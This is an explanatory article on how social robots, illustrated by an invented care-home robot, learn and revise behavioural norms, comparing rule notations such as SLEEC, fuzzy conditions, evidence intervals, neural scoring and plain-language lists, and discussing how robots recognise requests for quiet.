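# How social robots revise their behavioural norms after deployment

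## Which norms a social robot follows and why they change

A social robot interacts with people as they interact with each other, through speech, gesture, gaze and displays of emotion. In *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, a thesis on human-robot interaction, Lawrence (2023) adds that such a robot adapts its behaviour to that of the people around it. Researchers have in mind settings such as hospitals, schools, shops and private homes.

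A social robot starts work with rules about when to speak, whom to approach, what to clean and what to remind people of, and those rules go out of date. A manager may reschedule an activity, a ward may have an unwritten custom, or a resident may not want to talk that day. A person or program then has to decide whether to make a one-time exception or change the stored rule, and for which people and places. Roboticists and psychologists have studied parts of that decision, mostly in simulation and in short laboratory studies.

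The running example, which is invented, is a wheeled robot in a care home for older people. It has four standing rules: it stops when someone is in its path, reminds residents to take their medicine at a set time, greets people aloud, and vacuums the lounge at 15:00. All four are sensible on the day the robot is installed, but none covers what to do if a resident is asleep in the lounge at 15:00.

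### Norms, standing instructions, preferences and requests

People have different reasons for expecting the robot to follow the four rules, even if it stores them all in a similar form. Those reasons determine who can change each rule.

A norm is a rule about what to do or avoid in a given context that a community expects its members to follow. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define this more precisely by requiring that enough people in the community follow the instruction and that enough people demand of each other that they follow it. Queueing to order coffee meets both conditions. Taking milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, because many people do it but nobody expects it of anyone else. The definition doesn't require punishment, since a community might keep a norm without anyone ever having to enforce it.

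Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write the same idea as a tuple:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f represents whether people prescribe or prohibit the action and how strongly, on a scale that can run from −1 (strictly forbidden) through 0 (permitted) to +1 (strictly required). P is prevalence, the extent to which people comply. For the greeting rule, S is the staff and residents, C is meeting someone in a corridor, A is saying hello aloud, and D_f might be a mild +0.3. The notation is useful because each part can be wrong separately. Greetings may be welcome in the corridor but unwelcome in the chapel (C was too wide), or the staff may care about them far less than the designer assumed (D_f was too high).

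A standing instruction is a rule that the robot's operator has set to hold until it is withdrawn. The medicine reminder and the 15:00 vacuuming are examples. They apply because the operator has the authority to set them, whether or not anyone else in the building behaves the same way, so the reminder would still apply if every resident ignored it for a month.

A preference is what one person likes or dislikes. One resident enjoys a loud "good morning" and her neighbour hates it, but neither expects other people to follow her taste. A request applies to one occasion. If a man on the telephone says "quiet, please", his request lapses when the call ends.

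In practice these overlap. The rule about stopping is a safety instruction from the operator, but it is also a norm. Lawrence cites earlier work in which people expected robots not to block their way. The same words can also have several meanings. A resident who answers the robot's greeting with "not now" may be asking it not to talk for the next ten minutes, expressing a lasting dislike of talking machines, or explaining that nobody in this home speaks in the corridor during the afternoon rest.

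### What following norms requires of a robot

The psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and their collaborators have given the most developed account of what a robot would need. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed that the human norm system has four properties: flexible learning within a general logical format, structured representation, context-sensitive activation, and continuous updating. This proposal is theoretical, but the 2019 and 2020 papers derive requirements for robots from it and add some data.

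**Flexible learning.** People learn norms from several kinds of evidence, and the 2019 paper lists four: explicit instruction, patterns in others' behaviour, the advantages and disadvantages of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval. Each kind is incomplete. When people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see, so a robot that only watches will learn few prohibitions. People rarely praise each other for following ordinary norms such as standing in line. Disapproval is rarer in communities that follow their norms well, which are where one would want a robot to learn. The robot therefore has to accept all four kinds of evidence and record what it learns in one format, as prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions.

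Norms vary in strength, from suggestions to requirements and from disapproval to prohibition. Malle and his co-authors think of the norms for a place as a network, with strong, widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge. A robot therefore needs a strength attached to each rule so that it can break the weaker one when two rules conflict. The 2020 paper puts efficiency on the same scale as a mild norm, so vacuuming at exactly three o'clock would compete with letting someone sleep.

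**Context-sensitive activation.** Seeing a library brings "be quiet" to mind. To measure how closely norms attach to places, Malle and colleagues recruited 80 people online and showed each person pictures of four scenes from a set of eight, which included a beach, a boardroom and a restaurant. Participants had a minute per picture to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers then took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

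If that pattern is general, a rule requiring a behaviour in one room is a poor guide to the next room, though a rule prohibiting a behaviour is a somewhat better one. But a beach and a boardroom have little in common, and two lounges in one care home would surely share more.

A social robot must recognise where it is, who is present and what is going on. The 2020 paper describes a nursing robot that has the rule "be quiet" for patients' rooms and must later learn to announce itself when it brings medication. The two rules conflict only if the robot treats every visit to the room as the same context. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) gives the example of a voice assistant that cannot make such distinctions and so does not recognise that it should not read out the weather while its owner is asleep.

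Deciding which norms a social robot should follow is easier when its job is narrow. Malle pointed out in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that an elder-care robot has to know how to behave in a senior home but not in a kindergarten.

**Continuous updating.** Malle and Scheutz say in *Learning How to Behave* that designers cannot program the whole network of human norms in advance. In the 2019 paper, written with Bello, they propose a hybrid approach in which designers supply a starting set of norms and the robot amends it through instruction, observation and asking for advice. They reject trial and error among real people because those people would bear the consequences of the robot's errors.

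The 2020 version builds the starting set of norms from surveys, training materials, manuals and interviews. The robot, at first only a program, proposes plans for a task such as delivering medicine, and people from the community where it will work correct them in a text game or in virtual reality. A teacher can tell it that it has mistaken the context, lacks a norm, or has given a norm the wrong strength. The scheme had not been fully tested when the paper appeared. It also gives most detail on the period before the physical robot arrives, whereas the care-home robot needs to revise its norms afterwards. *SONAR* (Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a later control architecture for such revision, designed to let robots recognise, act on and learn social norms as they interact with people.

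Updating is hard partly because, as Malle and colleagues observe, people sometimes go on demanding a behaviour after most of them have stopped doing it. Staff who no longer greet each other in the corridor might still think the robot rude for rolling past in silence. According to a note in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, a norm typically needs a majority of the community to follow it, though the number can vary by community and type of norm. Another note allows for an "illusory norm", one that a person holds although the community neither follows it nor expects others to. A robot that keeps its greeting rule after the custom has ended is in much the same position.

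### Three occasions for revision

Suppose the manager announces that from Monday a singing group will use the lounge at three, and that the robot should vacuum at ten instead. Because the manager has specified the new procedure and its starting date, the robot should not wait for evidence from how residents behave. It does need to check that the speaker has the authority to change the schedule. The new rule should then replace the old one for everybody, because a robot that kept both would vacuum twice and drown out the singing.

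Some norms are unwritten customs that the robot has to discover. At this home, for example, nobody speaks for an hour after lunch in the east corridor, where several residents nap. The manual omits this custom and nobody thinks to mention it, so the robot's record was incomplete from the first day, though the norm itself has not changed. (*NormGym*, a testbed from 2026, puts artificial agents in this newcomer's position.) The robot may notice only small signs of the custom, such as a nurse's frown, a finger to the lips, or everyone else's silence. It can go quiet at the first sign, since a missed greeting does little harm. Before rewriting the rule, it should look for agreement among several people or ask a member of staff. If the custom proves real, the robot adds an exception to its greeting rule for that corridor and hour, and the rule still applies elsewhere.

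If a resident turns to the window and says she would like to be left alone, the robot should comply at once. But her wish is not evidence of how other residents want to be treated, and it may not be evidence of what she will want tomorrow. If the robot stores anything, it should record it under her name, with a date to check again. Malle and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn reward, does not by itself separate personal preferences from community norms. Her displeasure would count as a penalty for greeting, and the robot could become less likely to greet people who like to be greeted. It is harder to decide whether her wish also suspends the medicine reminder, because the operator set that rule for her health.

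A robot can do harm by confusing these occasions in either direction. If it treats one woman's wish not to be spoken to as a house custom, it stops speaking to lonely people who looked forward to the conversation. It may also mistake the manager's announcement for a personal preference and keep vacuuming at three whenever the manager is out of the room.

The robot learns of any of these through what people say and do. Explicit feedback is a signal meant to tell the robot something, such as "please be quiet". Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the robot has to infer a reaction, such as turning away or answering curtly. A sanction is a visible social response to a norm violation, such as a frown or a reprimand. Sanctions are informative because people who adopt a norm typically become motivated to enforce it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*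 describes. Implicit feedback is much harder to interpret. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a field study of reactions to robot errors, people also smiled, talked and looked away when the robot was working correctly, sometimes because of a phone or a passer-by.

### How people react when a robot breaks a norm

Lawrence reviewed 69 studies published between 2006 and early 2023 and found that people generally see robots that follow norms as more acceptable, trustworthy and effective, though the effect of a violation depends on context. Because some of those studies used videos or pictures of robots, Lawrence and his co-workers ran an experiment with a robot in the room.

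*The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that recruited 62 people, lost two to technical faults, and split the rest into two groups of 30. Each participant played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, taking turns to find objects in a laboratory. In one group the robot followed social norms. In the other it rammed boxes marked "fragile", stole a cup from the participant's bin, ran over into the participant's turn, and made a loud noise on finding an object, although the experimenters had told participants that colleagues nearby were doing noise-sensitive work. People in the second group trusted the robot less, enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort. The paper reports all three differences as significant.

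Of the four offences, the noise is the closest match for a care home, but the study cannot isolate its effect because everyone in the violation group experienced all four. Participants also believed that they earned two dollars for each object they found, so some of the lost trust may be resentment at the theft.

Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, tested three norm violations separately. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with NAO, a humanoid robot that an experimenter controlled from outside the room. The first two times the robot lost in the middle ten rounds, it cheated by changing its hand, swore, or insulted the player, depending on the group. In the control group, it announced that it needed to stretch its hand. All three violations drew significantly more emotional reactions than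 the stretch, on both occasions. Cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise, while swearing and insults more often produced amusement. That fits the earlier work reviewed in *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025), in which breaking a norm that people do not regard as critical could improve their view of a robot.

Yasuda and her co-authors also found that players whose robot cheated spoke, on average, 35% of all their words in the two rounds where it cheated. The figure was 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 7% for the hand stretch. Of the three violations, only cheating differed significantly from the stretch. People's faces showed that they noticed the swearing and the insults, but they did not reliably say anything to the robot about it. A robot that waited for spoken complaints would have missed many of these reactions.

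## Writing behavioural rules so that they can be revised

A resident's request for quiet changes how the care-home robot behaves next week only if a person or program can find its greeting rule and alter it. How hard that is depends on how the designers stored the rule. They can use at least four forms: structured sentences with "unless" clauses, norms that carry an interval of support, neural networks that score actions, and plain-language lists for a language model. The forms differ in what has to change when somebody adds an exception to the greeting rule, such as "not when the resident has asked for quiet", in whether a carer could read the result, and in how they represent uncertainty.

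### Sentences with "unless" clauses

SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed SLEEC rules in 2022 so that lawyers, ethicists and other people who do not program could write down how a robot should behave. A rule has this form:

when *trigger* then *response* unless *condition* in which case *other response*

The writer can add more "unless" clauses, called defeaters, which block or replace what the rule requires. The language also has deadlines ("within 10 minutes"). *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the language's "otherwise" construct for fallbacks.

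Townsend and her colleagues used a nursing home as their running example. A resident asks the robot to open the curtains, and it should open them. If she is undressed, it leaves them closed and tells her why. But if she is highly distressed, it opens them after all. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated this rule into propositional logic, so that a standard program can work out what the robot must do. In a slightly simplified form, the result is:

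(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The robot senses whether the resident asks (a), whether they are dressed (d), and whether they are highly distressed (h). The other letters stand for obligations to open the curtains (o), not to open them (n), and to say why (s). The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". Whenever the resident asks, exactly one of the three bracketed parts applies.

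The translation depends on the meaning of "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that Ana stays away if she is in Rome, but does not imply it, because a speaker can add that Ana may join remotely from Rome without contradicting herself. Troquard and colleagues therefore follow the logician W. V. O. Quine, who read "φ unless ψ" as "if not ψ, then φ". On this reading, "open the curtains unless she is undressed" gives no instruction for when the resident is undressed, so the words after "in which case" have to supply one.

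Quine's weaker meaning of "unless" lets a writer revise a rule by adding an exception to an exception. Under the stronger meaning, the first part of the curtain rule would already forbid the robot to open the curtains for anyone undressed, and the later clause about distress would contradict it.

### Why the order of the clauses matters

Troquard and colleagues nest the clauses, so that the robot considers distress only if the resident is undressed. Suppose an editor swaps the two clauses without changing a word inside them. The robot then considers undress only if the resident is distressed:

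| Resident who asks | Published order | Clauses swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Open | Open |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Open | Open |
| Undressed, calm | Keep closed and explain | Open |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open | Keep closed and explain |

The swap reverses the outcome in both cases the clauses were written for, so anyone who adds an exception has to decide its position as well as its content.

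SLEEC tools also differ in how they combine clauses. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the language in which the outermost true condition determines the result, whether or not the conditions inside it hold. This version brackets the clauses differently, an alternative that Troquard and colleagues mention only in a footnote. The curtain rule, with its clauses in their published order, gives the same results under both bracketings.

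*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine SLEEC rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, the robot shows the next exercise a minute after a patient stops exercising. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages him instead. If it has already encouraged him, it asks on its screen how he is. If he has physical problems from the exercises, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

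A patient may complete every repetition and then have a sore knee. With nested clauses, "too few repetitions" is false, so the robot never checks the knee and shows the next exercise. If the outermost true condition determines the action instead, the robot alerts the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose nesting to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. Still, a nurse who read the rule on paper could not tell which behaviour to expect. Anyone who writes such rules needs to know how the software combines the clauses.

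### Adding the request for quiet

In the notation that Calinescu and colleagues use, the greeting rule and its new exception look like this:

when MeetResident then GreetAloud
unless askedForQuiet then not GreetAloud

The first line is the old rule, unchanged. The same edit is messier in ordinary logic, because "if the robot meets a resident, it greets her" has to become "if the robot meets a resident *and she has not asked for quiet*, it greets her". Residents who have asked for quiet then need a separate line. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* describes a normalised version of SLEEC that removes the defeaters in this way to simplify automated analysis. It seems sensible to let people edit the version with "unless" and have software generate the normalised one.

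The words "then not GreetAloud" are easy to leave out. According to Calinescu and colleagues, when the deciding condition has no response attached, the rule does not apply. The robot would then have no duty to greet the resident, but it could still greet her for another reason. A resident who has asked for quiet presumably wants the greeting prohibited.

The robot also needs a way to know that askedForQuiet is true. Calinescu and colleagues give an example in which this was the harder part. Their home-care robot calls for emergency support when it finds someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent. But an unconscious person cannot assent, so the exception would block the call when it was most needed. The revised rule added a condition, userResponsive, which meant the robot also had to be able to ask whether the person is all right and check for a reply. For the greeting rule, the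 robot must remember who asked for quiet and when that request lapses. The SLEEC clause does not specify either. Calinescu and colleagues note a related difficulty with consent, which may need renewing only after days or weeks, whereas the robot's sensors take readings in fractions of a second.

The exception closely resembles an earlier one from De Sanctis and colleagues. Their robot encourages a patient who complains of being tired during an exercise, unless he has said that he prefers to exercise in silence, in which case it does nothing. This rule came from interviews with four academics who had published on SLEEC, and no patients took part.

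With their system, a robot could also receive such a change while it is working, because the rules sit in a separate model that engineers can replace without rebuilding the rest of the robot's software. The researchers generated 750 test cases with random conditions, and the system chose the expected obligations in all of them, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. They fed the conditions in directly, however, so the tests show that the software applies the rules correctly once it has the facts, but not that a robot can tell when a patient is tired.

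*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether people can write these rules. Eight people, most of them from outside engineering (one was a lawyer, another a doctor), wrote 233 rules with an early version of the paper's editing tool. The group and the researchers then used the tool to find 40 problems, such as rules that conflicted. The participants had trouble with the notation. They misspelled names or forgot to define events, and they often had to guess what was wrong because the tool did not point out such errors. The researchers have since added error checking and automatic completion. Reading a finished rule is surely easier than writing one, but none of the eight took part as a carer.

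### Conditions that hold by degree

In a standard SLEEC rule, a condition is either true or false. But it can be hard to say whether a user in a dressing gown counts as dressed, or whether one who is fairly upset counts as highly distressed. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) handle such cases with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. They also replace "unless" with a chain of conditions that they consider less ambiguous: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else, if she is not highly distressed, do not open them; else open them.

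The resident decides what counts as dressed. In one example, she gives a dress the value 1, nightwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a shirt 0.4 and socks 0.1, and sets a threshold of 0.8. A shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so she counts as dressed. Each kind of garment counts only once, so extra socks do not raise the total. In another example, one sock and a hat add up to 0.23, and the robot treats the user as undressed.

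Distress takes more steps. The software converts the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature into degrees of membership in categories such as "old" or "high". It then applies a set of rules, for instance that an old person with high readings on all three measures is highly distressed. Each rule i has a typical output D_i, which is 0.2 for low distress, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. It also has a weight w_i, equal to the weakest of its four matches. The final score is the weighted average:

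D* = Σ D_i w_i / Σ w_i

In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the final distress score is 0.635, above their threshold of 0.6 for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains even though the resident is undressed.

With a threshold of 0.6, the robot can act on high distress even when most of the weight is on medium. For example, if only the medium and high rules apply, with 55% of the weight on medium and 45% on high, the formula gives 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi justify the threshold by the areas of overlapping shapes in a diagram but leave out the detailed arithmetic, and they did not test the method with users. Anyone who adopted the method would have to choose the threshold by observing what happens to real residents.

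Fuzzy conditions add a second way to revise a rule, which is to change a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 would keep this resident's curtains closed without changing the sentence that staff read, so the numbers need to appear next to the rule. In the greeting rule, "has asked for quiet" can stay a yes-or-no condition, while "is dozing" could reasonably be a matter of degree.

A degree of truth does not measure how good the evidence is. For example, a distress score of 0.635 means that a person is fairly distressed, but it does not show whether the heart-rate sensor had slipped.

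### Norms with an interval of support

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book, represents both how much evidence there is and which answer it favours. Suppose the robot is estimating whether people expect it to greet them aloud in the east corridor. It divides a total weight of 1 among "yes", "no" and "yes or no", with "yes or no" holding whatever the evidence leaves undecided. After a few cheerful replies and one frown, it might put 0.5 on "yes", 0.2 on "no" and 0.3 on "yes or no".

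Belief in "yes" is the weight that supports "yes" outright, here 0.5. Plausibility is all the weight that is compatible with "yes", here 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. In general, if m(B) is the weight on a set of answers B,

Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B contained in A
Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B that overlap with A = 1 − Bel(not A)

The robot stores the interval [0.5, 0.8], and its width, 0.3, is the undecided part. The interval would be [0, 1] if there were no evidence, and [0.5, 0.5] if there were plenty of evidence, evenly split. A single probability of 0.5 could represent either situation, but they call for different behaviour. The robot should ask someone if it has no evidence, whereas if the evidence is evenly split, it has already asked and people disagree.

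In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) put norms of this kind on Pepper, a humanoid robot, using a format from earlier work by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle. Each norm names a context, an action, an interval, and whether the action is obligatory, forbidden or permissible. The researchers took Pepper to ten places on a university campus, two of each of five types, and it asked up to three yes-or-no questions in each place. In the first library, the experimenter answered that talking quietly was not permissible, and Pepper stored the interval [0, 0]. In the second library, the experimenter answered that it was permissible, and Pepper changed the interval to [0, 0.5].

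An interval of [0, 0] means complete certainty, which is a lot to conclude from one answer. Starting with a wide interval and narrowing it would make better use of the theory. The later interval of [0, 0.5] does not show whether Pepper is unsure about libraries in general or whether these two libraries have different rules. If the rules differ, the right revision is to split the context in two.

The greeting norm might look like this, with invented numbers:

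Obligatory [0.6, 0.9], in the corridor: greet aloud

Adding the exception means adding a norm for a narrower context:

Forbidden [0.9, 1], in the corridor with a resident who has asked for quiet: greet aloud

The old norm still covers this resident because she is in the corridor, so an engineer also has to narrow that norm's context or tell the software to prefer the more specific norm. A carer could follow the wording of the norms without much help, but would need somebody to explain the intervals. The intervals express how sure the robot is, which differs from the strength of a norm in the tuple that Malle and colleagues proposed, since a robot can be quite sure that people care only mildly about greetings.

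### A neural network that scores actions

A neural network can also use details of a scene, such as the type of room, the time, the number of people and how close they are, to score each possible robot action. On a scale from 1 to 5, greeting someone aloud in the corridor in the morning might score 4.2, and vacuuming beside a sleeping resident 1.3. The network learns from example ratings that people supply.

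No part of such a network corresponds to the greeting rule, because the same weights produce the scores for greeting, vacuuming and everything else. To add the exception, an engineer must first make sure that the request for quiet is among the inputs. If the network receives only a picture of the corridor, it will give the same score before and after the resident speaks. The engineer must then retrain the network on examples in which someone has asked for quiet and greeting aloud has a low rating. Retraining can also change scores that were meant to stay the same, so somebody must check those afterwards.

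A carer also cannot open the network and read what it has learned. In his thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) writes that systems that learn from large amounts of data or by trial and error cope well with complex surroundings, but nobody can be sure exactly what they have learned. He also sees limits to explicit rules, because people often have to write out by hand the reasons that suspend a norm and the reasons that bring it back into force, as distress does in the curtain rule. That work grows with the number of situations. His own design combines the two by having advisers that reason from explicit norms supervise a learning agent.

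A simple version of that combination would help the care home. The network scores the possible actions, and if the resident has asked for quiet, a separate rule then removes "greet aloud", whatever its score. Calinescu and colleagues propose such rules, which they call guardrails, and point out that engineers could update them without fully retraining the agent. They also list adapting to new norms during operation as an open problem.

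A single score does not show the source of doubt. A 3 out of 5 might mean that all the raters found the action tolerable, that half liked it and half hated it, or that the training data contained nothing similar. Some networks also produce a spread, which helps to separate these cases.

### A plain-language list for a language model

The last option is to write the rules in ordinary English and give them to a language model together with a description of the scene. The model's output names the action to take. The greeting rule and its exception are then two sentences:

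Greet residents aloud when you meet them in the corridor.
Do not greet a resident aloud if he or she has asked for quiet.

Adding the second sentence takes a few seconds and no training. Any member of staff can read the list and add doubts and reasons to it. For example, "Mr Hill probably prefers quiet after lunch, ask his daughter" would be hard to express in the other three forms. If staff note on the list that a resident gets migraines, the model might also infer that the robot should vacuum elsewhere.

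The drawback is that nothing fixes what the list implies. Troquard and colleagues had to settle several questions before they could translate the curtain rule. "Tells", for example, means "asks" when the resident tells the robot to open the curtains, and "says" when the robot tells her why it has not. They also had to decide what "unless" implies. An engineer writing a SLEEC rule settles such points once, in advance, and the decision stays on record. A language model has to interpret the sentences each time it receives them, and a different description of the same corridor could lead to a different result. It has to work out, for example, whether "asked for quiet" still holds the next morning and whether it covers the medicine reminder. Staff can easily see that a sentence is on the list, but they have to test the robot to learn how that sentence affects its behaviour.

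Words such as "probably" record doubt in a way that people understand, but they don't set a threshold. If the home wants the robot to ask a nurse whenever it is less than 80% sure, it needs a number from somewhere else.

### Matching the form to the rule

None of these researchers compared all four forms on one robot, so the choice has to rest on how each form works. SLEEC suits the rules that the operator sets and may have to answer for: stopping when someone is in the way, giving the medicine reminder, and keeping to the vacuuming times. These rules have few conditions, most of them clear, and the operator can show afterwards which rule was in force. Calinescu and colleagues' mealtime rule would be a good model for the medicine reminder, because it has the robot remind a busy user later instead of cancelling the reminder.

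An interval of support is more useful for unwritten customs while the robot is still learning them. The hour of silence in the east corridor could begin as a norm with a wide interval to reflect the robot's uncertainty. Once a member of staff has confirmed the custom, an "unless" clause can replace the interval.

Networks are best kept for behaviour that nobody would want to spell out, such as how close to pass someone or how loudly to speak in a half-full lounge. Plain-language notes suit personal wishes, which residents express in their own words and which may need a name, a reason and a review date. Misreading such a note usually does little harm.

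The request for quiet is also a personal wish, so a note is enough to record who made it and when it ends. But because the condition is clear and the resident will notice at once if the robot ignores it, the prohibition itself is safer as an explicit rule that the software checks before the robot speaks.

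## Recognising requests for quiet, politeness cues and signs of withdrawal

The greeting rule now has an exception for residents who have asked for quiet, but the robot can apply it only if its software recognises the request. Some residents will ask outright. Others will remark that it is getting late, thank the robot warmly when they want it to leave, or shut the door. Fainter signals have more possible explanations unrelated to wanting quiet, so the robot should give a single instance of them less weight.

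### Direct requests

A robot can detect the words "please be quiet" with a microphone and speech recognition, but its software must then determine whether the request was meant for the robot. The resident may have been talking to a neighbour or on the telephone, or the words may have come from the television. It helps to check whether the robot was making a noise at the time and whether the speaker was facing it.

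Some robots cannot process speech while they are talking, which is when people are most likely to ask for quiet. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a robot with this limitation, which showed a red light when it was not listening, with one that people could interrupt at any moment. Participants talked to each robot for seven minutes. Anyone who asked the first robot for quiet mid-sentence would have had to wait for the light to go out and ask again.

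A stop button lets users ask for quiet directly. Ritschel, Seiderer and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Linguistic Style for an Assistive Robotic Health Companion*, gave their robot a panel of ten physical buttons, one of which cut off its speech. They chose buttons over a touch screen because earlier research had found that older people had trouble with the timing of taps. A press leaves little doubt that the user wants the robot to stop talking, though it does not show for how long.

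### Indirect requests

People often say "It's getting late" to end a visit, although the words only describe the time. The philosopher John Searle analysed such remarks in a 1975 essay on indirect speech acts, in which a speaker does one thing by way of doing another. In his example, one student suggests going to the cinema and the other replies that she has to study for an exam. The first student can work out what she means in steps. Her reply should be relevant to the suggestion, but taken literally it neither accepts nor rejects it. Studying and seeing a film would each take up the evening, so she has given a reason for not going and is probably refusing. Searle stressed the "probably" because she could add "but let's go anyway" without contradicting herself.

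A robot needs context to recognise a polite refusal. Suppose it offers to read a story at nine in the evening and the resident says that it is getting late. To interpret this as a refusal, the software must combine her words with the robot's offer, the time, and the knowledge that a late hour is a reason not to start a story. If she says the same thing on the way to breakfast, she wants the robot to hurry up. If she says it at the window in December, she may only be remarking on how dark it is.

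Some indirect requests are so conventional that a robot could recognise them from a list of phrases. "Could you keep it down?" is literally a question about ability, but people almost always mean it as a request. "It's getting late" cannot go on that list, because someone might also say it at breakfast without wanting the robot to withdraw. A language model that receives the conversation, the time and the place can often infer what the speaker means, but it can also mistake ordinary remarks for hints.

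### Polite refusals

Hinting is one way to be polite. The best-known theory of politeness, set out in Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness*, published as a book in 1987, explains why people do it using the idea of face, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. For example, an offer puts pressure on the person who receives it, and refusing it slights the person who made it.

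Speakers can refuse bluntly ("Go away"), with friendliness ("You're a dear, but I'm worn out"), with deference ("I'm so sorry, would you mind coming back later?") or by a hint ("It's getting late"). They can also keep the refusal to themselves. Brown and Levinson argue that people choose a gentler form as the threat to face grows, and they express its weight, W, as a sum:

W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

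D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in that culture. None of the three has a unit, so the formula shows only the direction of each one's effect. A resident who regards the robot as a talking appliance has no reason to soften a refusal. One who suspects that it reports to the nurses may see it as having some power over her, and refuse so gently that the robot carries on. If so, the residents who feel least free to refuse will give the least direct refusals.

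A polite refusal can sound like consent. People tend to accept an invitation at once but pause before refusing one. They tend to refuse with thanks, a compliment, a reason or a postponement, often without saying "no". Software that searches for "no", or that rates the tone of a sentence as positive or negative, would probably count "Oh, that's very kind of you. Maybe later" as an acceptance, because it contains a compliment and something close to a yes. The pause is a clue, but a robot that starts talking whenever a person falls silent will interrupt that pause. A pause may also mean that the person did not catch the question or is still thinking, and "maybe later" is sometimes sincere.

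Politeness habits also vary. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that the concept of negative face fits Japanese badly, because politeness there has more to do with acknowledging one's place in a group than with protecting individual freedom. Individuals within one culture differ too. Ritschel and his co-authors tested a robot that could phrase the same health advice in eight ways, derived from Brown and Levinson's theory, from a direct command to a hint that left the user to work out the advice. A woman of 64 and a man of 61 each kept the robot at home for a week and pressed a button after its remarks to show whether they liked the wording. The woman, who rated 217 recommendations, preferred commands, requests and advice phrased as the robot's own goal. The man, who rated 188, preferred questions, indirect suggestions and hints, and liked requests least.

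With two participants, the experiment can show that preferences differ but not how often. It also tested the robot's own politeness, not its ability to recognise politeness in a person. It is more useful for recognition as evidence that even an explicit signal, such as a button press, can be a reaction to something other than what the robot is trying to learn about. When the robot read out the news, the woman consistently gave negative feedback to bad news, although the researchers had told her to judge only the wording. She also marked the robot down for repeating itself.

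### Curt answers, turning away, leaving and closed doors

Each of these forms of implicit feedback has several possible causes:

| Sign | What the robot can sense | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Curt answer | Few words, a sharp or flat tone | Pain, poor hearing, a television programme, her usual manner |
| Turning away | The angle of the head and torso | A noise, glare from a window, a visitor, a better ear on the other side |
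| Leaving | Growing distance, then nobody in view | Lunch, the toilet, a camera that has lost track of her |
| Closed door | A blocked doorway where the map has a gap | A nurse helping her wash, a draught, habit |

Two papers from September 2026, *When Should Robots Intervene?* and *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits*, show how robots usually measure the second and third signs. In both, software estimates which way a person's face and torso are pointing and how far the head is from the robot. The robot uses these three geometric measurements to infer engagement, which *When Should Robots Intervene?* defines as willingness to attend to the robot and interact with it.

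Withdrawal is harder to recognise when several people are present, as they nearly always are in a care-home lounge. A resident who turns from the robot to her neighbour may be joining a conversation. According to *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026), a review of robots that act without waiting for a command, these robots read gaze, distance and facial expression one person at a time, and researchers have paid much less attention to groups.

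People also turn away from a robot because it has stopped interacting with them. In *Dancing with a Robot* (2025), 18 participants met NED (Never-Ending Dancer), a robot that followed their movements and sometimes went into a sleep state. Eleven reacted badly almost as soon as it went to sleep, and disengaged. A robot that took this as a wish to be left alone would stay asleep, even though they wanted to keep dancing.

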